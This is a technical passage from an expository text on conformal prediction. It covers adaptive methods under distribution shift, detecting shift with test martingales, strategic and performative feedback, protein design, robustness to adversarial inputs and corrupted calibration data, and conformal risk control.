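If the true answer becomes known soon after each prediction, a user can react to misses without modelling the change. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed α in the calculation of the threshold with a value αₜ that changes at every step t:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the prediction set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger, and each hit raises αₜ by 0.0005. These changes cancel out when there are nine hits for every miss.

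For every sequence of data and every number of steps T,

| (misses in T steps)/T − α | ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

The proof needs no probability model. If αₜ falls below 0, the method returns every possible answer, which is always a hit, so αₜ rises. If αₜ exceeds 1, the method returns the empty set, which is always a miss, so αₜ falls. αₜ therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Its net change over T steps is γ times the difference between the target number of misses, α × T, and the actual number. Because the net change is limited, that difference is limited too.

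Gibbs and Candès applied the method to the daily volatility of 12 stocks. They presented results for four on which the ordinary method clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With γ = 0.005, the adaptive method's coverage over periods of about two years stayed within the range expected if misses were independent and occurred at a rate of 10%. The theorem's guarantee is much weaker. Starting from α₁ = 0.1, it bounds the coverage error by 181/T, which is about 18 percentage points after 1,000 steps and falls to one point after 18,100 trading days, or about 72 years.

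A more basic weakness of the long-run guarantee is that uninformative sets can meet it. The trivial mix of full and empty sets that satisfies conditional coverage also meets this target on any sequence, if one set in ten is empty. The update rule can produce nearly the same mix. With γ = 10 and α₁ = 0.1, a hit raises αₜ to 1.1, so the next set is empty and certain to miss. The miss lowers αₜ to −7.9, and the next eight sets contain every possible answer before αₜ is back at 0.1. Only the first of these ten sets gives the user any information. Yet with this step size the bound is 1.09/T, far tighter than with γ = 0.005.

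A small step size avoids these swings but reacts slowly. If a sudden change makes every finite prediction set miss, and the calibration scores stay fixed, αₜ falls from 0.1 to below zero only after 23 misses in a row. Later hits can offset these misses in the average coverage, but they don't help the people whose cases the sets missed.

Later methods try to do better over short periods. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) tunes the step size as data arrive and guarantees results close to those of the best step size in hindsight over every interval of a given length. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) cites several other extensions, including conformal PID control, which also responds to the accumulated errors and can use a forecast of the coming scores. Another extension reduces the step size over time so that the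 threshold settles if the data come from a single distribution. For arbitrary sequences, coverage guarantees still concern averages over time. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) adds guarantees about the size of the prediction sets. A predictor that switches between including every possible outcome and none would fail to meet them.

### Classes that lose all coverage

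A change in the data can also make coverage much less even across classes. Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, audited the CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP families of vision-language models. These models label an image by comparing it with short texts that name the possible classes, so they need no labelled training examples of those classes. Sharma and Dutta calibrated them on ImageNet photos at a 90% target and tested them on ImageNet-Sketch, which has about 50 drawings for each of the same 1,000 classes.

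Overall coverage was about 86% for all three families, only four points below the target. But coverage was about zero for the worst class and below 70% for 10–12% of the classes. With 50 drawings per class, almost no class would fall below 70% by chance if true coverage were 90% in every class. The problem partly existed before the shift, since coverage of the worst class was only about 20% on photos.

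Overall coverage stayed high because the sets contained the true label for 97–99% of the drawings that the model classified correctly. They contained it for only 65–75% of the drawings that the model misclassified, which made up the majority in the worst classes. The coverage of a class had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with the model's accuracy on drawings of that class, but a correlation of at most 0.19 with accuracy, confidence or coverage measured on photos. A user with only labelled photos would therefore have had little idea which classes were at risk of low coverage.

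Sharma and Dutta also tested several repairs. The table gives their results for CLIP.

| Calibration | Overall coverage | Worst class | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, from photos | 86.2% | 0% | 26.7 |
| One threshold per class, from photos | 87.3% | 0% | 45.3 |
| One threshold per cluster of classes, from photos | 83.0% | 0% | 29.6 |
| Conf-OT, which uses unlabelled drawings to realign the scores | 89.8% | 0% | 27.9 |
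| One threshold per class, from labelled drawings | 91.1% | 75% | 39.2 |

Separate thresholds for each class would protect against a change in how common the classes are. Here the images within each class changed, and the thresholds learned from photos had little relation to those needed for the drawings. Only labelled drawings helped the worst class, and even 15 per class, or 15,000 in total, raised its coverage to only about 53%. With a coverage target of 99.9% instead, the worst class had 31% coverage and the sets averaged 453 labels. Larger models were more accurate, but 10–13% of classes still had coverage below 70%.

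Overall coverage can also drop. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photos chosen because they are hard for classifiers, it fell to between 65% and 82%. *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift* (2023) found that even adding a translucent watermark to the test images lowered coverage for most of the models and methods it compared.

### Detecting a change

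Conformal scores can also show that exchangeability has failed. When the true answer for a new case arrives, the user computes the case's p-value, which is the share of all scores so far that are at least as large as the new one. If the data are exchangeable and the user breaks ties at random, these p-values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A run of small p-values therefore suggests that the model's errors have grown.

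Conformal test martingales, which Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2003, turn this evidence into a betting game. A bettor starts with $1 and stakes it on each new p-value before seeing it. In the version that Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use, each p-value p multiplies the money by

1 + ε(p − 0.5),

where ε is −1 for a bet on small p-values, 1 for a bet on large ones, and 0 for no bet. Under exchangeability p averages 0.5, so every bet is fair, and no strategy can be expected to make money. Ville's inequality, a standard result on fair games, then says that the probability of ever reaching $c is at most 1/c. An alarm at $100 has at most a 1% chance of ever going off by mistake, even if the user checks after every case for years.

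An alarm with so few false positives is slow to detect a real change. Each bet multiplies the money by at most 1.5, so turning $1 into $100 takes at least 12 cases, even if every error after the change is larger than any before it. In the retirement town, where coverage drops from 90% to 60%, a bettor who has $1 on the day of the change and always bets on small p-values gains about 10% per patient. The alarm then sounds after about 50 patients, and the prediction sets will have missed the outcome for about 20 of them.

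However, the bettor does not know when the change will come. While nothing changes, always betting on small p-values loses about 4% of the money per case, leaving about a hundredth of a cent after 200 patients. Practical strategies therefore spread the money over several bets and shift it among them as evidence arrives.

An ordinary martingale can also raise an alarm over harmless changes, such as an influx of younger patients whose outcomes are easier to predict. Prinster and colleagues avoid many of these alarms by computing the p-values with covariate-shift weights, which they estimate as the data arrive. An alarm then means that the relation between inputs and answers has changed, or that the inputs have changed too much for the weights to correct. A second martingale that uses only the inputs helps distinguish these causes. On medical survey data with a harmless shift, only the ordinary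 martingale raised an alarm. The weighted method's intervals became narrower while coverage stayed on target.

When the relation between inputs and answers changed in a harmful way, the weighted martingale raised an alarm after an average of 116, 173 and 190 cases on three data sets, with a false alarm probability of 1%. An earlier method that tracks the rate of misses directly took between 537 and 803 cases. Users can shorten the delay to between 102 and 156 cases if they accept false alarms that are at least 20,000 cases apart on average.

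Prinster and colleagues later corrected their main theorem, after a review with the AI model Claude Opus 5 revealed a missing condition. The condition is that new cases may depend on which cases came before, but not on the order in which they came. The kind of shift they monitored meets this condition, so their experimental results remain valid.

These delays are counted only in cases whose true answers are known. If the clinic measures a drug's effect after six weeks, the first patient affected by a change provides no evidence until then, and every patient who arrives in the meantime gets an interval based on the old threshold.

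## What happens when people or systems react to the predictor or attack it?

A predictor can change the data it is used on, whereas a clinic's patients grow older with or without a model. Spammers reword their messages once they know how a filter works, a loan changes the borrower's chance of repaying, and a laboratory that lets a model pick its next experiments ends up testing unusual molecules. An attacker may also alter an image or tamper with the calibration set to make the prediction sets fail. In all these settings, the calibration data no longer represent the new cases. How much of the coverage guarantee a user can restore depends on what they know about the reaction or attack.

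### People who change their inputs

*Strategic Conformal Prediction* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) considers people who alter their own data to keep an unwelcome label out of the prediction set. A student may want to remove "will drop out", because that label could deprive them of opportunities, and a spammer wants to remove "spam".

The user first lists the ways in which people might respond, usually from no change at all to increasingly costly changes. One recipe assumes that a person with input x weighs benefits against costs and switches to the input x′ that maximises

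benefit(x′) − cost(x, x′).

Another recipe simulates people who try several small changes, keep the best one and repeat. The number of rounds then measures their effort.

For each calibration case, the method computes the score under every listed response and keeps the largest. It sets the threshold from these worst-case scores. A new person's worst-case score is exchangeable with those of the calibration cases, so the rank argument applies as before. With probability at least 1 − α, the set contains the true answer whichever listed response the person chose.

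The guarantee requires two assumptions about how people respond to the predictor. First, their response must not change the true answer. A reworded spam message is still spam, but a student who studies harder to get a better prediction may actually become less likely to drop out. Second, the response can depend on the score function but must not depend on the threshold. The method needs the responses to compute the threshold. A user can avoid the second restriction by listing the responses people would make to every possible threshold, though a longer list can only enlarge the prediction sets.

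The table shows results at a 90% target when people weigh benefits against costs in responding to the model. Coverage here means the prediction set contains the true answer under every listed response. The adapted model was repeatedly refitted to data that people had altered in response to it.

| Data | Model | Coverage, ordinary method | Coverage, strategic method | Extra labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
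| Student dropout | ordinary | 57% | 90% | 1.08 |
| Student dropout | adapted | 76% | 91% | 0.52 |
| Spam | ordinary | 15% | 91% | 1.06 |
| Spam | adapted | 40% | 90% | 0.38 |

Protection can make prediction sets much larger, as in the spam example. There are only two labels, so sets can grow by 1.06 labels only if the ordinary sets average 0.94 labels or fewer. If they average close to 0.94, the protected sets almost always contain both labels, and the filter no longer separates spam from legitimate mail. Adapting the model makes the increase in set size considerably smaller.

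The protection also depends on the list of simulated responses. Coverage holds if people put in less effort than the user assumed, but it generally fails if they put in more, unless the user simulated so much effort that further rounds hardly change anything. Csillag and colleagues bound the loss of coverage by the average total variation distance between the actual response and the closest one on the list. For deterministic responses, even a slight mismatch makes this distance 1 and the bound useless, so they advise simulating partly random responses.

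### Deployment that changes the outcomes

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, allow the outcomes to change as well as the inputs. They call a predictor performative if deploying it changes the data. D(f) is the distribution of the data after the user deploys predictor f. The user then retrains on the new data and deploys the new predictor, which changes the data again. This may settle at an equilibrium f\*, a predictor with the lowest average loss on the data its own deployment produces. Mahrous and Di Pietro want 1 − α coverage for cases from D(f\*).

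They measure the strength of the feedback by a number L such that, for any two predictors f and g,

TV(D(f), D(g)) ≤ L × distance(f, g).

Their example is a bank that lends to every applicant whose credit score, between 0 and 1, is at least θ. Receiving a loan changes an applicant's probability of default by λ. If the bank moves the cutoff from θ to θ′, the data change only for applicants whose scores lie between the two. When the density of scores is at most B, these applicants make up at most B × |θ − θ′| of the total, so the data change by a total variation distance of at most λB × |θ − θ′|, and L = λB. Suppose a loan raises the probability of default by 20 percentage points. If scores are spread evenly, B is 1 and L is 0.2. If scores cluster near the cutoff with a density of 5, L is 1, and moving the cutoff from 0.60 to 0.61 can change the data by a total variation distance of 0.01.

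The value of L depends on how the user measures the distance between predictors. If the bank expresses its cutoff on a scale from 0 to 100, L falls by a factor of 100, even though the borrowers behave as before. A critical value of 1 therefore makes sense only on a suitable scale. The scale in the proof below is suitable because the predictor is itself a probability, and retraining multiplies small changes in it by up to L.

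### The impossibility theorem at L = 1

Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that if L is at least 1, no method with a fixed number n of observations can guarantee, in every environment that has an equilibrium, both coverage of at least 1 − α at equilibrium and a positive probability that the prediction set leaves out at least one possible answer.

The proof uses a yes-or-no outcome and no inputs. The predictor is a number θ between 0 and 1, the predicted probability of a yes, and retraining sets θ to the observed share of yeses. There are two possible environments, and ε is a tiny number:

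- in the rising environment, the probability of a yes is θ + ε, but never more than 1 − ε;
- in the falling environment, it is θ − ε, but never less than ε.

In both environments, the probability changes by at most as much as θ does, so L = 1 suffices. At an equilibrium, θ equals the probability it produces. In the rising environment this happens only at the cap, where θ = 1 − ε and almost every outcome is a yes. In the falling environment it happens only at θ = ε, where almost every outcome is a no.

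Yet whatever θ the user deploys, the probability of a yes differs by at most 2ε between the environments. One can therefore simulate both with the same random numbers so that each outcome differs with a probability of at most 2ε. With 1,000 observations and ε = 0.000005, the two data sets are identical with a probability of at least 99%, even if the user chooses each θ in light of earlier results. The published proof reaches the same conclusion with a different measure of distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Given the same data, a method returns the same set, but {yes} is almost always right at one equilibrium and almost never right at the other, and the reverse holds for {no}.

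That leaves the empty set, which Mahrous and Di Pietro dismiss as never valid. This is correct if every calibration sample must give 90% coverage, but the usual conformal guarantee only requires 90% on average over calibration samples. A predictor that returns the empty set one time in ten, and the full set otherwise, meets that guarantee. Its average coverage is exactly 90% in every environment, whatever L is, and each empty set leaves out an answer, so the theorem as stated is false under the usual guarantee.

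The two environments do imply a weaker result. A method with 90% average coverage must return both answers at least about 80% of the time. In the rising environment, the empty set and {no} almost always miss, so the method can return them at most about 10% of the time. In the falling one, the same limit applies to the empty set and {yes}. Together, these three sets can therefore appear at most about 20% of the time. In general, a method with average coverage 1 − α must return both answers at least about 1 − 2α of the time.

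The theorem holds if coverage is required for every calibration sample, but then L = 1 is no longer special. Suppose there is no feedback, and the outcome is a fair coin toss whatever the user deploys. Neither {yes} nor {no} has 90% coverage, so any valid set must include both answers.

The construction is more informative about environments where a good small set exists. Someone who knew the equilibrium could return a single answer in either environment and almost never be wrong. With L = 1, for every sample size there is a pair of environments in which that answer cannot be determined from the data. Without feedback, a few observations would be enough to distinguish an outcome that is nearly always yes from one that is nearly always no. In a simulation of the two environments, this ambiguity led Mahrous and Di Pietro's algorithm to return both answers in over 99.7% of runs with 5,000 or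 more observations.

### Stopping the retraining

The theorem concerns coverage at equilibrium, which a user does not have to reach. If the bank stops retraining and draws a fresh calibration set from people responding to the deployed model, the calibration cases and the next case are exchangeable again, so the ordinary guarantee holds for any L. In the example, a user who keeps θ at 97% will see about 97% yeses in both environments, so {yes} is a valid and informative set. Reaching an equilibrium from θ = 50% with ε = 0.000005 would take about 100,000 rounds of retraining.

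This solution assumes that people have finished adjusting to the model and that they react to its predictions rather than to the prediction sets. If they react to the sets, a new threshold changes the data again. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) addresses this feedback. According to Mahrous and Di Pietro, it keeps the expected value of a chosen loss below a limit at every retraining step, but limiting that loss does not in general guarantee coverage.

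A user who learns the true answers quickly can also apply Gibbs and Candès's adaptive rule, because its long-run guarantee holds even when feedback produces the data, but the prediction sets may again be very large.

### The cost of weaker feedback

Even when L is below 1, small errors still grow on the way to equilibrium. Suppose the probability of a yes is a + Lθ. At equilibrium, θ equals this probability, so θ = a/(1 − L), and an error of δ in a becomes an error of δ/(1 − L) in θ. With L = 0.9, an error of one percentage point in a becomes an error of ten percentage points in θ.

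To reach the same accuracy at equilibrium as without feedback, the user must therefore reduce the error in the estimate of a by a factor of 1/(1 − L). Statistical errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so this requires 1/(1 − L)² times as much data. This factor, which Mahrous and Di Pietro call the price of performativity, is 4 at L = 0.5 and 100 at L = 0.9.

The main algorithm achieves this rate, up to logarithmic factors, if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and its curvature does not amplify the feedback. It repeatedly deploys a predictor, collects data and retrains, then averages the later predictors, deploys the average and calibrates on fresh data. If the deployed predictor is at distance r from equilibrium, its sets have coverage of at least 1 − α − Lr on equilibrium data. A second algorithm makes weaker assumptions about the loss and needs an amount of data that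 grows as 1/(1 − L)³.

In simulations with L between 0 and 0.7, the number of observations needed to bring excess miscoverage below two percentage points followed 107/(1 − L)² + 97 fairly closely. It rose from about 200 without feedback (L = 0) to about 1,300 at L = 0.7.

They also state that no informative method can work with less data, but the proof has a gap. In one of its two environments, neither of the two possible answers reaches the target coverage on its own. A method that must return a single answer fails there even with unlimited data, so its failure doesn't show how much data is needed. The argument that errors grow by 1/(1 − L) does not depend on this proof.

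Mahrous and Di Pietro then tested their algorithm on credit data from the "Give Me Some Credit" competition, with simulated applicants who manipulate their data. They compared it with ordinary split conformal prediction, calibrated on records from before the manipulation. As manipulation became stronger, the ordinary method's coverage fell well below the 90% target, while its intervals stayed about the same width. The new algorithm kept coverage close to 90% by using markedly wider intervals.

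Unlike the baseline, the new algorithm both retrained the model and calibrated on fresh data. The experiment did not test the old model with fresh calibration data, which should also reach 90% coverage by the exchangeability argument. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against calibrating on old records, but it does not show that coverage requires retraining to equilibrium. Retraining might still make the intervals narrower.

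Mahrous and Di Pietro recommend estimating L from pilot deployments. If L is 1 or more, they advise limiting how strongly the predictor influences decisions, since more data will not help. A bank could do this by giving the model less weight near the cutoff.

### Systems that choose their own data

A system that selects its own inputs also changes the data, but in a way the user knows. In *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) consider an engineer who trains a model on measured proteins and uses it to design a new protein with higher "fitness", such as brightness. This process favors proteins with high predicted fitness, and some of those predictions are high only because they are wrong. Fannjiang and colleagues call this kind of change feedback covariate shift: the training data determine which inputs come next, but the outcome for a given input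 stays the same.

The remedy is to weight the cases as for an ordinary covariate shift, except that the design distribution depends on which protein is treated as new. If known protein i had been the new one, the engineer would have trained the model on the other proteins, including the one that is now new, and would have designed from a slightly different distribution. The weight of protein i is its probability under that distribution divided by its probability under the original sampling. The engineer can compute the first probability from the design procedure, and often chose the sampling method that determines the second. With separate training and calibration sets, the model is fixed before calibration, so the design distribution is the same for every protein.

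Fannjiang and colleagues tested the method on a collection of 8,192 fluorescent proteins whose brightness had all been measured. The design procedure chose each protein with a probability proportional to e^(λ × predicted brightness), so a larger λ favors proteins with higher predicted brightness more strongly. At λ = 6, a protein with a predicted brightness one unit higher than another's is about 400 times as likely to be chosen. In the blue fluorescence data, coverage stayed close to the 90% target and never exceeded 92.4%. But at λ = 6 with 96 or 192 training proteins, many intervals contained the entire range of brightness in the collection.

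A larger test used over eight million variants of a virus shell protein, which gene therapies use to deliver genetic material. Coverage was again close to 90%. The share of infinite prediction sets was near zero up to λ = 4, but exceeded 17% at λ = 7. An infinite set means that the design has moved too far from the data. In the red fluorescence data, predicted brightness kept rising with λ, so the predictions alone gave an engineer no reason to stop at λ = 2. Beyond that value, however, the intervals became so wide that fewer of them lay entirely above the brightness of an existing protein.

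*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* extends this to many rounds of selection. Its general theorem covers any joint distribution with a density. Given the n + 1 cases without their order, the weight of case i is the probability that it came last. This is the sum of the probabilities of all orderings that end with case i, divided by the sum for all orderings. Computing it requires knowing the joint distribution, which conformal prediction is supposed to avoid. The computation also takes (n + 1)! evaluations, or about 40 million for ten past cases.

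The calculation becomes manageable when a system chooses the inputs and the probabilities of outcomes for a given input stay fixed. Those unknown probabilities then appear in every ordering and cancel, which leaves only the system's selection probabilities. The method approximates the remaining sum using the last few rounds. In protein design, it kept coverage on target for ten rounds when it used the last three or four, while methods that accounted for no feedback or only one round of it lost coverage. Some of its intervals were infinite here too. It also maintained coverage over 70 rounds of active learning, where a model selects the cases with the most uncertain predictions for labeling. Other methods, including Gibbs and Candès's adaptive rule, failed to maintain coverage in that test.

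### Choosing how far a system may go

An engineer can use weighting to measure how uncertain a chosen design is. But if the engineer then uses the prediction sets to pick the design procedure, that choice depends on the calibration data, so the guarantee no longer applies. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) solves this by making the choice part of the calibration.

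A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The method starts from a safe policy, whose rate of constraint violations is known to be acceptable, and an optimised policy that no one has tried yet. It combines them by giving each action a probability proportional to

min(optimised probability, β × safe probability).

Suppose the safe policy chooses actions A, B and C with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the optimised policy chooses them with probabilities of 10%, 20% and 70%. With β = 2, the smaller of the optimised probability and twice the safe probability is 0.1 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.2 for C. Dividing these by their sum gives the combined policy probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40%. If only C violates the constraint, and does so half the time, the violation rate is 5% under the safe policy, 35% under the optimised policy and 20% under the combined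 policy.

In practice the violation rates are unknown, so the method estimates them from past actions, weighting each action by how much more likely the combined policy is to take it. It starts with a small β, which gives the safe policy, and raises β until the estimate plus a safety margin would exceed the user's limit α. This is a form of conformal risk control, which bounds an expected loss instead of the miscoverage rate.

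The guarantee is slightly weaker than α. For violations that count as 0 or 1, and a limit below 50%, the expected rate is at most

α + (1 − α) × instability,

where instability measures the relative change in β when one calibration case is replaced. With α = 20% and an instability of 5%, the bound is 24%. The theorem also assumes exact weights, which are too expensive to compute, so the experiments used estimates.

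Prinster and colleagues tested the method on an artificial biological sequence design task, with a small language model proposing sequences. Without control, the share of infeasible sequences soon exceeded 80%. With control, it stayed near the chosen limit, and limits somewhat above 60% led to slightly better designs, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. Such a limit would be far too loose if a violation could injure someone. In active learning with a limit of 20%, the method kept violations at that level while the model's test error fell.

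This works because the probabilities of the system's actions are known and the world responds to each action as it did before. The guarantee does not cover cases where the system encounters a different mix of situations or where people learn to exploit the system.

A bank could put its lending problem in this form by treating the loan decision as an input. In Mahrous and Di Pietro's example, the default rate for a given credit score and decision stays the same, and only the bank's rule changes. But a bank with a strict cutoff has never lent to anyone below it, so no weighting of its records can represent those borrowers. It would first have to make some loans at random.

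### Attackers who alter the inputs

An attacker who changes an image slightly can make a classifier give the true label a very low probability. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) traces robust conformal methods to Gendler and colleagues, who showed in 2022 that standard prediction sets lose coverage under such attacks. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) requires robust sets to cover the true label with probability at least 1 − α, even when the attacker picks the worst change within a distance ε of the original input.

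A robust method replaces each candidate label's score with a lower bound on that label's scores over all inputs within ε of the one received. The original image is one of those inputs, so the bound for the true label is no larger than its score on the original image. If that score was below the threshold, the true label stays in the set.

One way to obtain the bound is to use a network whose score changes by at most K for each unit of distance between inputs. Subtracting Kε from every score then gives a valid bound and has the same effect as raising the threshold by Kε. Gendler and colleagues instead used randomized smoothing, which averages the score over many noisy copies of the input so that a small change in the input shifts the average only slightly.

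The earlier fox squirrel example shows why this enlarges the sets. There, the threshold of 0.85 admitted labels with an estimated probability of at least 0.15, giving {fox squirrel, marmot}. If an attack can change the score by 0.10, the method must admit labels with a probability of at least 0.05, so grey fox joins the set. If an attack can change it by 0.15, the threshold rises to 1 and every set contains all labels. A less sensitive network gives smaller sets. In Csillag and colleagues' spam results, a worst-case method added 1.06 labels per set for an ordinary model and 0.38 for an adapted one.

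*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) tested conformal prediction on CIFAR-10, using clean images for calibration and attacked images for testing. Prediction sets built without allowance for an attack lost coverage as the attacks grew, though smoothing the score reduced the loss. Sets built for the size of the attack kept their coverage.

If the attacker exceeds ε, the guarantee no longer applies. When the score changes by at most K per unit of distance, an attack of size 2ε can raise the true label's score by up to 2Kε, while the set allows for only Kε. Coverage is still at least the share of clean images whose true-label scores are Kε or more below the original threshold. That share may be 80% or close to zero, depending on how the scores are distributed. The limit ε also applies only to the chosen measure of distance. Rotating a photo by a few degrees may leave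 it recognisable but change many pixels by large amounts.

### Attackers who corrupt the calibration data

Robust scores do not help if the attacker can alter the calibration set. The effect on coverage can be calculated from the ranks of the scores alone. With 1,000 calibration cases and a 90% target, the threshold is the 901st smallest score. If an attacker replaces the 50 cases with the largest scores with very easy ones, the threshold drops to the original 851st smallest score, and average coverage falls to 851/1,001, or about 85%. The attacker doesn't need false labels, because easy cases with correct labels also have low scores.

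In general, m corrupted cases out of n can lower average coverage by at most m/(n + 1). A user who suspects up to 50 corrupted cases can compensate by using the 951st smallest score. But this makes it easier for an attacker to inflate the prediction sets. If the attacker gives 50 cases enormous scores, the 951st smallest score is one of them, and the sets contain every possible answer.

Using the 950th smallest score as the threshold protects against both attacks if at most 49 cases are corrupted. Corrupted low scores cannot push the threshold below the original 901st smallest score, and corrupted high scores cannot reach 950th place. This method therefore tolerates corruption of up to a fraction of about α/2 of the calibration set, which is 5% at a 90% target. At a 99% target the limit is about 0.5%, so an attacker can reach it by corrupting about five of 1,000 calibration cases.

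## What does coverage say about rare and severe errors?

Coverage counts every miss equally, however severe the consequences. Suppose one patient in 10,000 suffers a life-threatening fall in blood pressure after taking the clinic's drug, and the prediction sets miss every one of these cases. These misses add only 0.01 percentage points to the miscoverage rate. At a 95% target, the sets may miss the outcome for 500 of every 10,000 patients, so the guarantee can hold even if the sets never include the most dangerous outcome.

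Prediction sets may also miss such cases more often than ordinary ones. When the score is the absolute residual, the intervals miss exactly the cases with the largest errors, and the size of those errors does not affect the intervals. In the example with 19 houses, the largest residual, $11,300, was above the 90% threshold. If the model had been wrong about that house by $1 million, every interval would have been the same.

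The clinic could raise its overall coverage, but to guarantee by this means alone that the sets include the outcome in 90% of the dangerous cases, it would have to limit all misses to one in 100,000. It could also treat the dangerous fall as a class with its own threshold. That takes nine such cases, and the clinic would expect to treat about 90,000 patients before seeing that many. It could use cases from other hospitals, but only if they are exchangeable with its own.

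Coverage limits only how often errors occur on average, whereas a worst-case bound rules out an error, for example by proving that a forecast is never off by more than two metres. Robust prediction sets against altered images combine the two, since they allow for the worst attack of a given size but their guarantee is still an average over images. A sample alone cannot establish a worst-case bound, because an event that never occurred in it may still be possible.

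### Calibration data for small error rates

The split method gives a finite interval only if n is at least 1/α − 1. For each error rate α, the table shows this minimum, the number of cases needed to be 95% sure that one's own calibration set achieves that rate, and the expected number of misses in a million uses.

| Miscoverage level | Cases for a finite interval | Cases for 95% confidence | Misses per million uses |
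|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 100,000 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 29,956 | 100 |
| 0.0001% | 999,999 | 2,995,731 | 1 |

With the minimum number of calibration cases, n, the threshold is the largest calibration score. No calibration case exceeds it, so the calibration set resembles n trials without a failure. The probability that all n scores fall in the lowest 1 − p of the population is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when p is about 3/n. A user can therefore be 95% sure that the miss rate is below about 3/n. The miss rate averages 1/(n + 1) over calibration sets. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives the same bound for the failure rate of software after n runs without a failure.

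Even an error rate of one in a million leaves a considerable risk over a million uses. Suppose a user calibrates on 999,999 cases, sets the threshold at the largest score, and applies it to a million new cases. The expected number of misses is one. If all the cases are exchangeable, each is equally likely to have the largest score. At least one miss occurs if a new case has it, and the chance of that is about 50%. Reducing this chance to 5% takes 19 calibration cases for every future use, or 19 million in total.

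Knowledge from outside the sample can reduce the number of test runs needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* considers a program that engineers have proved correct for all inputs except those in a region with probability w. They need to test only that region, which reduces the number of runs by a factor of 1/w. If w is 1%, certifying a failure rate of one in a million takes about 30,000 runs instead of 3 million. The calculation assumes that the engineers know exactly how often each input will occur in use.

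### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, replace the miscoverage rate with the expected value of a loss that the user chooses. Suppose a boatyard puts up a flood barrier every day, as high as the forecast water level plus a safety margin λ. The loss L(λ) is the flood damage on that day, which never increases when the margin does. Let B be the largest possible damage and α the average daily damage the owner will accept, both in dollars. From n past days, the method selects the smallest λ for which

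(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

If the days are exchangeable and some margin is large enough to keep every day's damage at or below α, the expected damage on the next day is at most α.

The proof uses a second margin, λ′, the smallest at which the average damage over all n + 1 days, including the new one, is at most α. Nobody can compute λ′ in advance. The formula uses the worst possible damage B for the new day, so the margin it gives is never smaller than λ′, and the damage is never larger than it would be with λ′. Since λ′ does not depend on the order of the days, each of them is equally likely to be the new one. The expected damage on the new day with margin λ′ is therefore the average over all n + 1 days, which is at most α.

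Ordinary conformal prediction is a special case, in which Angelopoulos and Bates describe miscoverage as an average loss that counts a miss as 1 and a hit as 0. With B = 1, the formula allows at most α(n + 1) − 1 misses among the calibration cases, which gives the usual threshold.

Because damage cannot be negative, the term B/(n + 1) alone must not exceed α. If the worst flood costs $1 million and the owner accepts average damage of $100 a day, the method needs at least 9,999 days of records, or about 27 years. With only that many days, the margin must be large enough to have prevented all damage on every recorded day. If the worst flood costs $10 million, the minimum rises to 99,999 days, or about 274 years. If damage has no upper limit, the method cannot be used.

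Unlike coverage, this guarantee becomes stricter as errors become more expensive. If the average loss is at most $100, a $1 million loss has a probability of at most one in 10,000. However, the method needs as much data as a miscoverage level of one in 10,000 would, so it does not solve the shortage of rare cases.

The guarantee is still an average. In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 images of gut polyps to calibrate a model that marks the pixels belonging to a polyp. They set a 10% limit on the average share of those pixels it missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the model missed 9.9% on average. A model could meet this limit by missing a tenth of every polyp or by missing one polyp in ten completely, and the second would be much worse for the patients whose polyps were missed.

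A large B makes the guarantee more sensitive to changes in the data. If new days differ from the calibration days by a total variation distance of 0.01, the expected loss can rise by up to B/100. For the boatyard, that is $10,000 a day, which is a hundred times the target.

The proof requires a loss that never increases with λ. If the owner also counts the cost of building the barrier, a higher margin can increase the total, and the expected loss can then come close to B whatever the target. Replacing each loss with the largest loss at the same or any higher margin restores the guarantee but may require far too much caution. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this remedy with a less cautious one, which applies the same operation to the average loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a guarantee for the less cautious version in the limit of large samples, but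 none for finite ones. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the original proof really depends on stability, meaning that adding one case barely changes the chosen setting, so the method can also work for other losses if it is stable.

### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) avoids the condition on the loss by treating calibration as a series of significance tests. For each candidate setting, it tests the hypothesis that the expected loss exceeds α, so a small p-value is evidence for the setting. The method returns every setting that passes, and with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, all of them have an expected loss of at most α. The user can choose any of them, such as the one with the lowest barrier. The settings can also have several parameters.

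Testing many settings increases the chance that a bad one passes by luck. The simplest correction is to divide δ by the number of settings. A better one is to test the settings in an order fixed in advance, usually starting with the most cautious, using the full level δ for each and stopping at the first failure. A bad setting can then pass only if the first bad one in the order passes, which happens with probability at most δ.

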